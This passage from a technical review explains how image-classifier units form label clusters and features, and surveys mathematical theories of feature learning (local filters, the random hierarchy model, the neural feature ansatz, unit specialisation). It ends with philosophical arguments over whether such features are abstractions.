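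Suppose that the image is a cat and that each of these 150 units adds 1 to the score of every label in its cluster. The cat score is 150. Each unit also supports two wrong labels, which makes 300 wrong votes. Spread evenly over the other nine labels, they give each one

$$\frac{2 \times 150}{9} \approx 33$$

The correct label therefore leads by 150 to 33, a ratio of 4.5. The other 362 units contribute little on average. Tzach and colleagues put the ratio above 5, because units also tend to give slightly negative scores to labels outside their clusters. In general, with N labels and clusters of s labels, the ratio is (N − 1)/(s − 1), so smaller clusters give the correct label a clearer lead.

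The argument shows how units that cannot classify an image alone can do so together. It relies on averages, and the scores for a particular image can differ greatly from them, which is one reason the network is right only 94% of the time. It also simplifies by assuming that wrong votes are spread evenly. If half of the units that support "cat" also support "dog", dog receives 75 votes, and the ratio of cat votes to dog votes falls to 2.

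Removing about 150 of the layer's 512 units at random did not reduce accuracy. Tzach and colleagues note that ten labels can form only 120 different sets of three, which the remaining units can still cover. But removing many units that support the same label reduced accuracy substantially.

### Larger datasets

Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, applied the method to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and to EfficientNet-B0, a more compact convolutional network:

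| Network and images | Layer | Accuracy | Clusters per unit | Labels per cluster | Noise entries per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.2% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 16 of 10,000 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 13 | 74.5% | 1.7 | 7.7 | 277 of 10,000 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | last | 86.7% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 32 of 10,000 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | last | 75.0% | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1,058 of 1,000,000 |

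Clusters stay small even with 1,000 labels, which is good evidence that the pattern is not specific to CIFAR-10. But the two rows for VGG-16 are a problem for the explanation of accuracy. By the formulas of Meir and colleagues, the correct label receives about 27 votes on average in layer 10, and a wrong label about 1.1. In layer 13, they receive 67 and 19. The ratio of correct to wrong votes per label falls from 24 to less than 4, yet accuracy hardly changes. Meir and colleagues consider layers 11 to 13 redundant for such small images, and they warn that the ratio cannot predict which of two designs will be more accurate. The ratio is therefore more useful for describing how votes combine than for judging how well a network will perform.

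### Removing connections between units with different labels

If units work mainly through their label clusters, a network should work without most of the connections between units that share no label. Meir and colleagues first tested this on the label scores of VGG-16. They removed 95% of the weights, all outside the units' clusters, and accuracy returned to about 75% after brief retraining.

Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, extended the test to convolutional layers. In an 11-layer version of VGG trained on CIFAR-100, they kept a connection between units in neighbouring layers only if the two had at least one label in common. This removed from 50% to 90% of the connections, depending on the convolutional layer. They also removed similar numbers at random:

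| What they removed | Accuracy at once | Accuracy after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 76% | – |
| connections between units with no common label | 75.8% | 76% |
| random connections between units | 1% | 61% |
| random individual weights | 1% | 68% |

In the first result, accuracy barely fell even before retraining, which shows that the clusters contain information about which connections matter. However, random removal is a weak baseline because it removes strong and weak connections alike. Units that support the same labels probably have stronger connections, so removing the smallest weights might have worked as well.

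In another experiment, Tzach and colleagues gave each unit an arbitrary set of labels before training and connected only units that shared a label. The trained network reached 75.7% accuracy. A network can therefore learn within such a division, although this test removed fewer connections in most layers. We also cannot tell from the accuracy alone whether the units came to support their assigned labels.

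### Whether a unit with three labels detects a part

The method records which labels a unit supports, but not what in the image activates it. A unit that supports cats, dogs and horses might detect snouts, fur, four legs or grass, or it might respond to something different in each class. Showing that it detects snouts would require both a comparison of its responses with labelled snouts and an ablation.

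In the published examples, it is hard to name a part that the grouped classes share. One unit in layer 13 supports labels 1, 5 and 8, which are cars, dogs and ships in CIFAR-10's usual order, counting from 0. A unit in layer 10 has one cluster of aeroplanes, deer and trucks, and another of cars, birds and dogs. These are only two units, but they show that a unit can have a clean label cluster without an obvious concept.

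The method also cannot show whether a unit divides the images of a class, because it adds up the scores for all images with the same label. A unit that gives 8 for half of the cats and 0 for the rest has the same total as one that gives 4 for every cat. Their rows for "cat" would be identical, even though only the first unit divides the class.

### One network for several tasks

Hajaj and Gillies asked whether one network can learn several tasks as well as separate networks can. They chose ten ImageNet classes from each of ten categories, including birds, cars, snakes and furniture. They trained one 34-layer residual network on all 100 classes, and ten more networks, with the same hidden layers, on one category each.

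The separate networks had an average error of 17.18%, and the shared network 18.28%. The shared network put only 2.36% of the test images in the wrong category, so most of its mistakes were between similar things, such as two kinds of lizard. It classified about a third of the classes more accurately than the separate networks did.

Hajaj and Gillies conclude that the network broke the large task into smaller ones and learned them simultaneously, but the accuracies could also arise without this. If telling a snake from a car is easy, adding cars to a snake classifier will do little harm, however the network arranges its units. As a control, Hajaj and Gillies divided 100 randomly chosen classes into ten random groups, and the shared network did much worse than the separate ones. But random groups mostly contain unlike things, so the separate networks had an easier task. In a related experiment,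 the average error was 4.81% for ten random classes and 10.1% for a hundred.

The network may not have fully used the categories on its own either. When Hajaj and Gillies added the category to each training label, the error fell from 18.28% to 17.3%. They did not examine individual units, so the network could have separate sets of units for birds and cars, or units that serve both.

### Subproblems in networks that learn arithmetic

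The clearest examples of a task split into subproblems come from networks that learn algebra instead of images. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* studies networks that learn to combine the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. It reports that each set of neurons with similar activity solves a smaller problem that narrows the answer to a class of candidates. The output layer then adds the sets' contributions to find the answer.

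Addition on a clock with 15 hours, numbered 0 to 14, shows how this can work. To add 7 and 12, one set of neurons could find the sum's remainder after division by 3, and another its remainder after division by 5. The sum is 19, so the remainders are 1 and 4. The only hour with both remainders is 4, so the answer is 4.

Real networks seem to use a looser version. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that many neurons respond to groups of numbers that only approximately match exact remainders of this kind, although it began with the hypothesis that networks learn the exact ones. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues report in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* that neurons respond only to exact groups of this kind in a different family of algebraic tasks. The publications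 page of Mila, a Canadian AI institute, lists a July 2026 study that extends the analysis to yet another family. The idea that networks solve all such tasks by dividing them remains a conjecture.

In the clock example, every sum needs both remainders, so both sets of neurons work on every input. But in the divide-and-conquer account of image networks, different units handle different subsets of the images.

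## Mathematical accounts of how features form under gradient descent

Measurements of trained networks show which features exist, but not why gradient descent produces them. A mathematical model can connect a feature to a particular cause, such as a property of the images or the size of the starting weights. To build such a model, researchers have to simplify the network, the data or both. Most of the models below are linear or have only one hidden layer, and the proofs about deep convolutional networks assume artificial data.

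### Why filters become local

The edge detectors in AlexNet's first layer are small partly because its designers made the filters 11 pixels wide. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested whether a network without this restriction would also learn local filters. They used fully connected networks with one hidden layer, in which every hidden unit has a weight for every pixel.

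Their images are artificial. For each image of 28 by 28 pixels, they generated random values z that vary smoothly across the image, then calculated the brightness of each pixel as

$$x_{ij} = \frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)}$$

Here ψ is an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, g is the gain, and Z keeps the pixel variance at 1. A small gain gives blurry images. With a large gain, most pixels take one of two extreme values, and sharp edges appear where z changes sign. The two classes differ only in how quickly brightness varies across the image, and a given pattern is equally likely to appear at any position.

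A network with 100 hidden units classified over 98% of these images correctly. About half of its units had developed large weights in one small region and weights near zero elsewhere. The others had wave-like patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local a unit's weights are with the inverse participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

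If n weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/n. A unit that uses nine pixels equally therefore scores 0.11, and one that uses all 784 equally scores 0.001.

To find out which property of the images led to local filters, Ingrosso and Goldt made a second set by drawing pixels from a Gaussian distribution with the same correlations between pairs of pixels. In a Gaussian distribution, the averages and pair correlations determine everything else, so these images have no sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate on them, but none of its units developed a local filter. This is strong evidence that, in this task, local filters depend on relationships among more than two pixels.

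Pair correlations are not enough because they depend only on the distance between two pixels, wherever in the image the pixels are. The patterns that best summarise such correlations are waves that extend over the whole image, so nothing in them favours one region over another. Ingrosso and Goldt made this precise for a single hidden unit. Leaving out the average over the two classes, its weights change according to

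$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \alpha\,C w + \beta\,\Delta T(w, w, w)$$

The matrix C contains the pair correlations. ΔT contains the part of the four-pixel correlations that does not follow from the pair correlations, and it is zero for Gaussian images. The weights never became local when the ΔT term was dropped, but with the term included they became more local as the gain increased.

The same distinction appeared over the course of training. A theory that uses only pair correlations accurately predicted a network's error at first, but failed around when the weights started to become local. The network therefore learned from the simpler statistics first, which is consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that networks learn easy features before hard ones.

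A convolutional layer needs more than local filters, because it applies the same filter everywhere. The fully connected network came close to this when it had about as many hidden units as the image had pixels. Its local filters were then similar in shape and together covered the whole input. Ingrosso and Goldt also trained a small convolutional network on a one-dimensional version of the task. Its filters closely resembled those of the fully connected network, and their shape hardly changed when the permitted width rose from 9 pixels to 59. So the shape of a convolutional filter can come from the statistics of the images as well as from the size its designer chose.

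Local filters can also form without labels. Olshausen and Field showed this in 1996 with sparse coding, a method that represents each image with as few active units as possible. The learned units had local receptive fields similar to those of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images.

The result is harder to extend to ordinary photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks trained in the standard way to classify images do not develop a convolutional structure. These networks may have too little training data, since some of Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments used 100,000 training images for every pixel. Their artificial images also contain no objects, so the theory explains why a filter might be local but not why a deeper unit would respond to wheels.

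### Why coarse distinctions come before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied the order in which a network learns to distinguish things. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties, such as "can fly". It has one hidden layer but no ReLU, so its output is simply

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

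Such a network is called deep linear. It can compute only what a single layer of weights can, but its weights change differently during training. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the starting weights and learning rate are small, the loss is squared error, and the inputs are uncorrelated.

Under these assumptions, the correlations between items and properties determine what the network learns. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits them into modes:

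$$\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}$$

Each mode is one distinction. The list v gives each item's position on it, the list u gives the properties that go with it, and s is its strength.

An example adapted from Saxe and colleagues has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Apart from the mode for what all four share, the strongest mode separates animals from plants. Its strength is √3, or about 1.73, in units where the canary–salmon distinction has a strength of 1.

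Let a(t) be how much of a mode the network has learned by time t. It starts at a small value a₀ and follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where τ depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layer, and both start out small. As the weights grow, they speed each other up, and stronger modes accelerate sooner. If a mode starts at ε, it comes within ε of its full strength after

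$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

Without a hidden layer, the time is τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on the strength. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are:

| Distinction | Strength | With a hidden layer | Without a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals and plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| canary and salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

At time 3, the network with a hidden layer has learned 95% of the animal–plant distinction but only 29% of the canary–salmon one. The network without a hidden layer has learned 95% of both. The order of learning therefore comes from the combination of depth and the strengths of the distinctions.

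The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. When a network has learned what all four items share and what animals share, but cannot yet distinguish a canary from a salmon, it outputs 0.5 for "can fly" for both. The salmon's value rises from near zero and later falls back to zero, although the training data never change.

The network learns the strongest distinctions first, and whether those are the broad ones depends on the data. Broad distinctions are strongest when the data form a tree in which items inherit their properties from shared ancestors, with occasional changes along the branches. Saxe and colleagues proved this for one way of generating such data. They also describe hierarchies in which a middle or lower level is strongest, which the network would learn first.

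A category can also be too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose that K_o of N_o items form a category marked by K_f of N_f properties. Each of these properties occurs with probability p in members of the category, while the background probability is q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

and show that the network does not learn the category if C is 1 or less. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties then has a coherence of about 1.26, just enough for the network to pick it out.

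It is unclear how much of this applies to image classifiers. The order of learning is not limited to linear networks, since a nonlinear network in an earlier simulation also separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish. But the theory determines only the directions in which a hidden layer represents these distinctions. The equations allow any rotation of the hidden layer, so they give no reason to expect a single unit to represent "animal".

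The training signal also differs, since Saxe's network learns many properties of each item, whereas an image classifier usually learns one label per image. The correlations between images and labels have at most as many modes as there are classes, so a linear classifier could not learn to separate roses from sunflowers if both were labeled "flowers". Explaining how parts and clusters within a class emerge from labels alone therefore requires a nonlinear network.

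### Why networks build wholes from parts

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, used nonlinear networks, including deep convolutional ones, and simplified the data instead. They generate each example from its label using what they call the random hierarchy model:

1. Choose one of n_c class labels.
2. Replace the label with one of m groups of high-level features. Each group contains s features in a fixed order.
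3. Replace each of these features with one of m groups of s lower-level features.
4. Continue until there have been L rounds of replacement. The network receives only the features from the last round.

The rules that assign groups to features are chosen at random, then kept the same for all examples. No group belongs to two different features, so the input always determines the label. Groups that stand for the same feature are synonyms, because exchanging one for another never changes the class. In photographs, a dog's head facing left and one facing right might be synonyms, since either can be part of a dog.

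An input consists of d = s^L features, and the number of possible inputs is

$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

In the experiments, fully connected networks with one hidden layer had to see a substantial fraction of all these inputs before they could classify new ones. Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed far fewer, approximately

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the error on new examples was less than a tenth of the error from guessing. Deep, fully connected networks gave similar results. With eight classes, m = 8 and s = 2, the two formulas give:

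| Levels L | Features in an input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |

Each extra level multiplies the number of examples needed by only 8, but squares the number of possible inputs. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues guess that L = 3 and that m is between 5 and 15, which gives about 1,000 to 30,000 images. This is comparable to what modern networks need, but the check is rough because nobody can count the levels or synonyms in real photographs.

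#### Merging synonyms

A network can be trained on few examples if it learns to treat synonyms alike. Once a layer gives the same activations for every group that stands for "head", the next layer can work with heads and ignore how each one is made up. This reduces the number of features by a factor of s at every level.

To test whether trained networks do this, the researchers replaced all the groups at one level with randomly chosen synonyms and measured how much a layer's activations changed:

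$$S = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert^2}$$

Here f gives the layer's activations, x′ is the input x with synonyms exchanged, and y is an unrelated input. If S is 0, exchanging synonyms does not change the activations. If S is near 1, it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated input does.

In the convolutional networks, S fell towards zero at about the training-set size at which the networks learned the task. From the second layer on, the activations hardly depended on which of the lowest-level synonyms was present. Synonyms at each higher level merged one layer later. The networks therefore merge small parts in earlier layers than large ones, as in the usual account of edges, parts and objects. But they learned all the levels at about the same training-set size, rather than one by one as the amount of data increased.

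#### Why labels are enough to reveal synonyms

A network can detect unlabeled synonyms from their correlations with the classes. Suppose 70% of the images with a left-facing head in a certain position show dogs, and the same is true of right-facing heads. If only 10% of the images with a door in that position show dogs, the two heads are more likely to be synonyms of each other than of the door.

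With few examples, random errors hide these differences. If v is the number of different features at each level, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the true differences between groups and the random errors, both relative to the average, as

$$\text{difference} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m v}{m^L}}, \qquad \text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_c\, m v}{P}}$$

The two are equal when the number of examples P is n_c m^L, the same number the convolutional networks needed. They also showed that a single step of gradient descent is enough to give synonyms the same activations in a small network that sees only one group of input features. The gradient for each group depends on how often the group occurs with each class, and with enough data these frequencies are the same for synonyms.

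To test this explanation, the researchers removed the correlations by choosing rules under which every group is equally common in every class, so that only complete combinations reveal the label. Convolutional networks of the right depth then did little better than guessing in most of these tasks, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks also lost their advantage in "lazy" training, in which the hidden features barely change. These results are strong evidence that, on data of this kind, deep networks succeed by learning features from correlations between parts and labels.

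#### From experiments to a proof

Cagnetta and colleagues found the formula for deep networks through experiments, and proved only part of the explanation, for the small network. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network on such data with a number of examples close to m^L. They train one layer at a time. Their argument requires three conditions:

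- **Correlation.** The label is correlated with the low-level parts, so that the lowest layer can learn something useful before the layers above it have learned anything.
- **A clean signal.** While a lower layer learns from the labels, it does not overfit to structure that higher layers should handle. Otherwise errors could grow from layer to layer.
- **Identifiable features.** A layer that fits the signal also learns features that the next layer can use. They need not match the original rules exactly.

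Ren and colleagues call these conditions sufficient but not necessary. They also assume that the designer knows s, so that each filter covers exactly one group. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) contains a related proof for residual networks, also trained layer by layer, and gives windows and wheels as examples of lower-level features. Ordinary training updates all layers at once, so neither proof describes how a standard image classifier learns.

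The random hierarchy model is the closest of these theories to the claim that deep convolutional networks assemble objects from parts. Its merging of synonyms also resembles InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, which combines units for left-facing and right-facing heads. However, real parts overlap, vary continuously and can appear anywhere, unlike those in the model. S also describes a whole layer, which could merge synonyms even if none of its units responded to just one kind of part.

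### Formulas for the features of a whole layer

The neural feature ansatz is a conjecture about which features a trained layer emphasises. Let W be the layer's weights, h its input, and ∇f the gradient of the network's output with respect to h. The ansatz states that, for some positive power p,

$$W^{\top} W \;\propto\; \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_i\, \nabla f_i^{\top}\right)^{p}$$

The left side measures how strongly the layer as a whole weights each direction in its input. The matrix in brackets, the average gradient outer product (AGOP), measures how strongly the network's output depends on each direction. For example, if the output is 3h₁ + h₂, every gradient is (3, 1), and the AGOP has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The ansatz then predicts that the layer gives much more weight to h₁ than to h₂.

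*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found support for the ansatz in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. But the ansatz began as an observation, with no proof that it must hold. The paper proposes an alternative that follows directly from the condition for training to stop.

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss. When training has converged, the gradient with respect to W is zero, so

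$$\lambda W + \nabla_W L = 0$$

where L is the loss without weight decay. Multiplying by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives the theorem:

$$W^{\top} W = -\frac{\text{average of } g\,h^{\top}}{\lambda}$$

Here g is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the layer's input h, and the average is over all training examples. The two sides agree, for example, in a layer with one weight w and output wh. If the only training example has h = 1 and a target of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and λ = 0.1, training stops at w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, so w² ≈ 0.826. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is (0.909 − 1) × 0.909 ≈ −0.0826, and dividing it by −λ also gives 0.826.

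Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared both formulas with the converged weights of fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the theorem generally matched more closely. They also constructed a task in which the ansatz fails. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but nearly every example is (1, 1, 0, 0). The output on these examples depends on x₁ and x₂, so the AGOP emphasises them. The rare other examples require much larger weights for x₃ and x₄. After training, the theorem's prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to the actual matrix, while the AGOP's was below 0.068.

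The theorem has a firmer basis but applies in fewer cases. It requires weight decay and holds only once training has converged. For most of training, its two sides have a low correlation. It also only sets a condition on the final weights, and many different sets of weights could satisfy that condition.

Neither formula can settle whether single units represent concepts. If Q rotates the units of the layer, then

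$$(QW)^{\top}(QW) = W^{\top} Q^{\top} Q W = W^{\top} W$$

so a layer with one unit for wheels and one for dogs can have the same WᵀW as a layer in which both units mix the two. Network Dissection does distinguish between such layers, as the rotation of AlexNet's units showed.

### When single units specialise

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which different inputs require different features. Its networks are fully connected, have one hidden layer of 4,096 units, and predict a number instead of a class.

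In the simplest version, each input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster, because in cluster c, number c is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 are random, and in cluster c the answer is a nonlinear function of number 25 + c alone, plus a little noise. The function varies between clusters. The last ten numbers are irrelevant. This is roughly like photographs, where wheels help to identify vehicles and beaks help to identify birds.

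The network receives no cluster labels. To measure whether a unit's weights concentrate on one cluster, they define a specialisation score. If μ_c is the direction that identifies cluster c and v_c is the direction that determines its answer, the score for a unit with weights w is

$$S = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{\langle w, \mu_c\rangle^2 + \langle w, v_c\rangle^2}}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A unit with weights of 3 and 4 on one cluster's two numbers and a weight of 1 elsewhere scores 5/√26, or about 0.98. A unit with weights of 3 and 4 on each of two clusters scores only 0.71. A unit counts as specialised if it scores at least 0.9.

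The monosemanticity score measures responses instead of weights. For a unit with output h that specialises in cluster c,

$$M = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h^2 \mid c]}{\sum_{r} \mathbb{E}[h^2 \mid r]}$$

For example, if the average squared output is 6 for the unit's own cluster and 0.1 for each of the other 24, M is 6/8.4, or 0.71. A unit that responds equally to all 25 clusters has an M of 0.04.

The experiments compared four activation functions: ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. A ReGLU or SwiGLU unit multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate, and counts as specialised only if both sets of weights align with the same cluster. "Active" units are those that together account for 99.9% of the total importance, measured by the size of their weights.

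| Activation function | Active units | Specialised, as a share of active units | M above 0.5, as a share of specialised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% |

When they randomised the directions of the weights, almost no units reached 0.9, so the specialisation is not due to chance. ReLU had the lowest share of specialised units but the highest number, about 610, because many more of its units were active. Most of those active units did not specialise.

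A specialised unit can still respond to many clusters. The number that determines the answer in one cluster also varies in all the others, where it is irrelevant. A unit with a large weight on that number and a small weight on the cluster's identity therefore responds in every cluster. In a harder version with 50 clusters, whose directions were not at right angles, 22.2% of the active ReLU units specialised, and 99.5% of those had an M above 0.5, so the proportions depend strongly on the data as well as the activation function.

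#### A proof that units specialise early

Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that specialisation must occur in a simplified version of the task. They assume unlimited data and a ReLU network whose hidden weights start random and very small and whose output weights start at zero. The clusters may overlap, and the answer in each cluster is the same cubic function applied to a different input direction. Early in training, every hidden unit's weights come to lie almost entirely in the two directions that belong to a single cluster.

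The unit's starting weights determine which cluster this is, and every cluster is equally likely. With K clusters, K ln(K/η) units are enough to cover all of them with probability at least 1 − η. For 25 clusters and a probability of at least 95%, that is 156 units.

The proof works because the network's output is close to zero at first, so the units hardly affect one another. Each unit's weights turn towards directions that correlate with the answer, and the cubic function favours aligning with one cluster, so a small initial preference grows. As a simplified example, suppose a unit's weight vector has length 1 and its correlation with the answer is the sum of the cubes of its alignments with the clusters. Aligning with one cluster gives a correlation of 1, while aligning equally with two gives 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71.

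This differs from the mechanism proposed for the winner-take-most effect, in which specialisation depends on the difficult samples still to be learned after the network has learned most of the others. The theorem also covers only how the weights align, so it does not prove that each unit responds only to its own cluster.

#### The gain in data efficiency

The second theorem compares networks with kernel methods, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. One of these methods, the Recursive Feature Machine, uses the AGOP matrix to determine which input directions count most towards similarity, and applies the same matrix to all inputs.

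In the clustered task, the AGOP loses essential information about which direction belongs to which cluster. It is averaged over all the clusters, so it gives equal weight to every direction that matters in at least one of them. A network with specialised units retains this information.

For this theorem, Abedsoltan and colleagues assume that the cluster can always be identified perfectly and that the answer is a bounded function without sudden jumps. The network's error approaches zero as the number of clusters K grows if the number of examples grows in proportion to K⁷. The kernel methods keep a substantial error when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of K, even if these methods are given the exact AGOP.

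The proof concerns the network that best fits the training data under a limit on the total size of its weights. It does not involve gradient descent, and training is not guaranteed to find that network. The bound is also much larger than practical numbers, since 25⁷ is about 6 billion, while the experiment with 25 clusters used 500,000 training examples.

In experiments with gradient descent, the Recursive Feature Machine did about as well as the networks when the data had one or two clusters, but the networks did better when there were more. This agrees with the theorem, though it does not show that specialisation caused the difference. Abedsoltan and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Kawata and colleagues (2025), who studied similar clustered data and found that, under their assumptions, an ordinary network did not detect the clusters efficiently. Only a mixture of experts, which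 has separate subnetworks and a component that chooses between them, detected them efficiently.

These are the strongest mathematical results in favour of the idea behind the divide-and-conquer account, because they concern single units, and those units find clusters without being given cluster labels. But separating the clusters directly improves performance on this task, since a network that confuses them will use the wrong number to predict the answer. An image classifier is trained with the same label for every cluster within a class, so separating those clusters may help it less. None of these experiments or theorems involves a convolutional network.

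#### The effect of the starting weights

Whether units specialise can also depend on how the network is initialised. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear network with two hidden units and one output. They call the network specialised if one unit accounts for the whole relation between input and output while the other stays inactive. The units compete because whatever one learns leaves less for the other to learn.

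If a unit has incoming weights w and an outgoing weight h, its imbalance is

$$\lambda = h^2 - \lVert w \rVert^2$$

In this model, training changes both terms by the same amount, so the imbalance stays at its starting value. The unit's speed of learning depends on

$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}$$

where s is again the strength of the correlation between input and output. With s = 1, a balanced unit has k = 2, while one with an imbalance of 3 has k ≈ 3.6. If the faster unit finishes before the slower one has really started, the slower unit has nothing left to learn. If their speeds are similar, they share the task.

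Earlier work had suggested that the activation function determines whether units specialise, with sigmoidal units specialising and ReLU units not. By choosing suitable starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network that specialised and a sigmoidal one that did not. Their formulas hold only for the linear network and assume that each unit's weights line up with the task early in training, but this counterexample comes from nonlinear networks.

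They also tested a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few values and then reconstructs it. Smaller starting weights made the individual values correspond more closely to separate properties of the input, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same. Two networks can perform about equally well on the same data and still differ in how clearly their units separate features. If this also holds for image classifiers, some of the differences between their units may come from the starting weights rather than the photographs.

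## Arguments over whether these features are abstractions

The mathematical theories explain how units can specialise, but they do not establish whether a specialised unit has learned an abstraction or a concept. Philosophers disagree about this partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they set different requirements for a concept. Experiments such as ablations can resolve disputes about the evidence, but not about whether concepts require consciousness.

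### Transformational abstraction

In 1690, John Locke pointed out that the general idea of a triangle has to cover every triangle, though no triangle can have both three equal sides and three unequal ones. He wrote that the idea must be "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him for it. Berkeley and David Hume proposed instead that people reason about triangles in general by letting particular triangles stand for the rest. This doesn't explain how the mind picks suitable examples, an ability Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

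All three were empiricists, who held that ideas come from experience. Buckner (2018) argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that deep convolutional networks perform a form of abstraction that solves both problems.

Buckner treats each image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. The front and back views of a chair can look very different, so their points may start far apart. The points for chairs and for other things are also tangled at first, like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. Each layer of the network changes the distances between the points. If the chairs end up closer to one another than to other things, the network has a general representation of chairs that depicts no particular chair. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction.

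Filters and pooling contribute to it in different ways. As an example, take rows of six pixels. Rows in one category have two bright pixels side by side, and rows in the other have a gap between them. A filter adds each pair of neighbouring pixels and subtracts 1, and then ReLU and max pooling follow:

| Row | Pixels | After the filter and ReLU | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| side by side, on the left | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
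| side by side, on the right | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| with a gap, on the left | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The top and middle rows belong to the same category, but in the original pixels the top row is more like the bottom row, differing from it in two places and from the middle row in four. After filtering alone, it is still more like the bottom row, differing from it in one place and from the middle row in two. After pooling, the top and middle rows have the same value.

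In experiments with the random hierarchy model, convolutional networks learned to give interchangeable parts the same activations, which supports this account. But a network can also learn to ignore differences that matter. BagNets classify most ImageNet photographs correctly even though they ignore how an object's parts are arranged. High accuracy therefore does not show that a network has abstracted what makes something a bicycle.

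Buckner answers Hume's problem by proposing that a system could run the transformations in reverse, from the general representation back to a particular example. This works only if the system keeps enough information about the example. In the table, the pooled value is 1 no matter where the bright pair was, so pooling discards the pair's position. Zeiler and Fergus had to record such positions separately to project activations back to pixels. Image generators are better evidence for this part of the argument, because they produce particular doors and trees that suit their surroundings.

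#### How much comes from experience

Buckner's version of empiricism holds that categories come mostly from general-purpose learning mechanisms rather than ones built for particular subjects, but it does not claim that the mind starts as a blank slate. Buckner extended the argument in a 2024 book, which New Books Network's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* places between blank-slate empiricism and theories of innate, specialised faculties. According to Words and Objects' *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, Buckner now claims that suitably trained deep networks can explain a wide range of human and animal abilities.

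Rothschild (2026) defends a more modest conclusion in *The New Associationism*. He argues that the success of gradual error correction in image recognition, language and games supports the old view that learning consists of adjusting associations in response to experience. But he adds that this success also depends on architectures that go well beyond anything the associationists envisaged.

That qualification matters for Buckner's argument because engineers designed convolutional layers to apply the same filter everywhere, so the networks do not learn to do this from training. Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected networks learned similar filters from artificial images, but ordinary training on photographs does not produce them. Experience therefore explains only part of a convolutional network's tolerance to changes in position. Vision transformers recognise photographs well without alternating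 layers of filters and pooling, so these operations are probably not the only route to abstraction.

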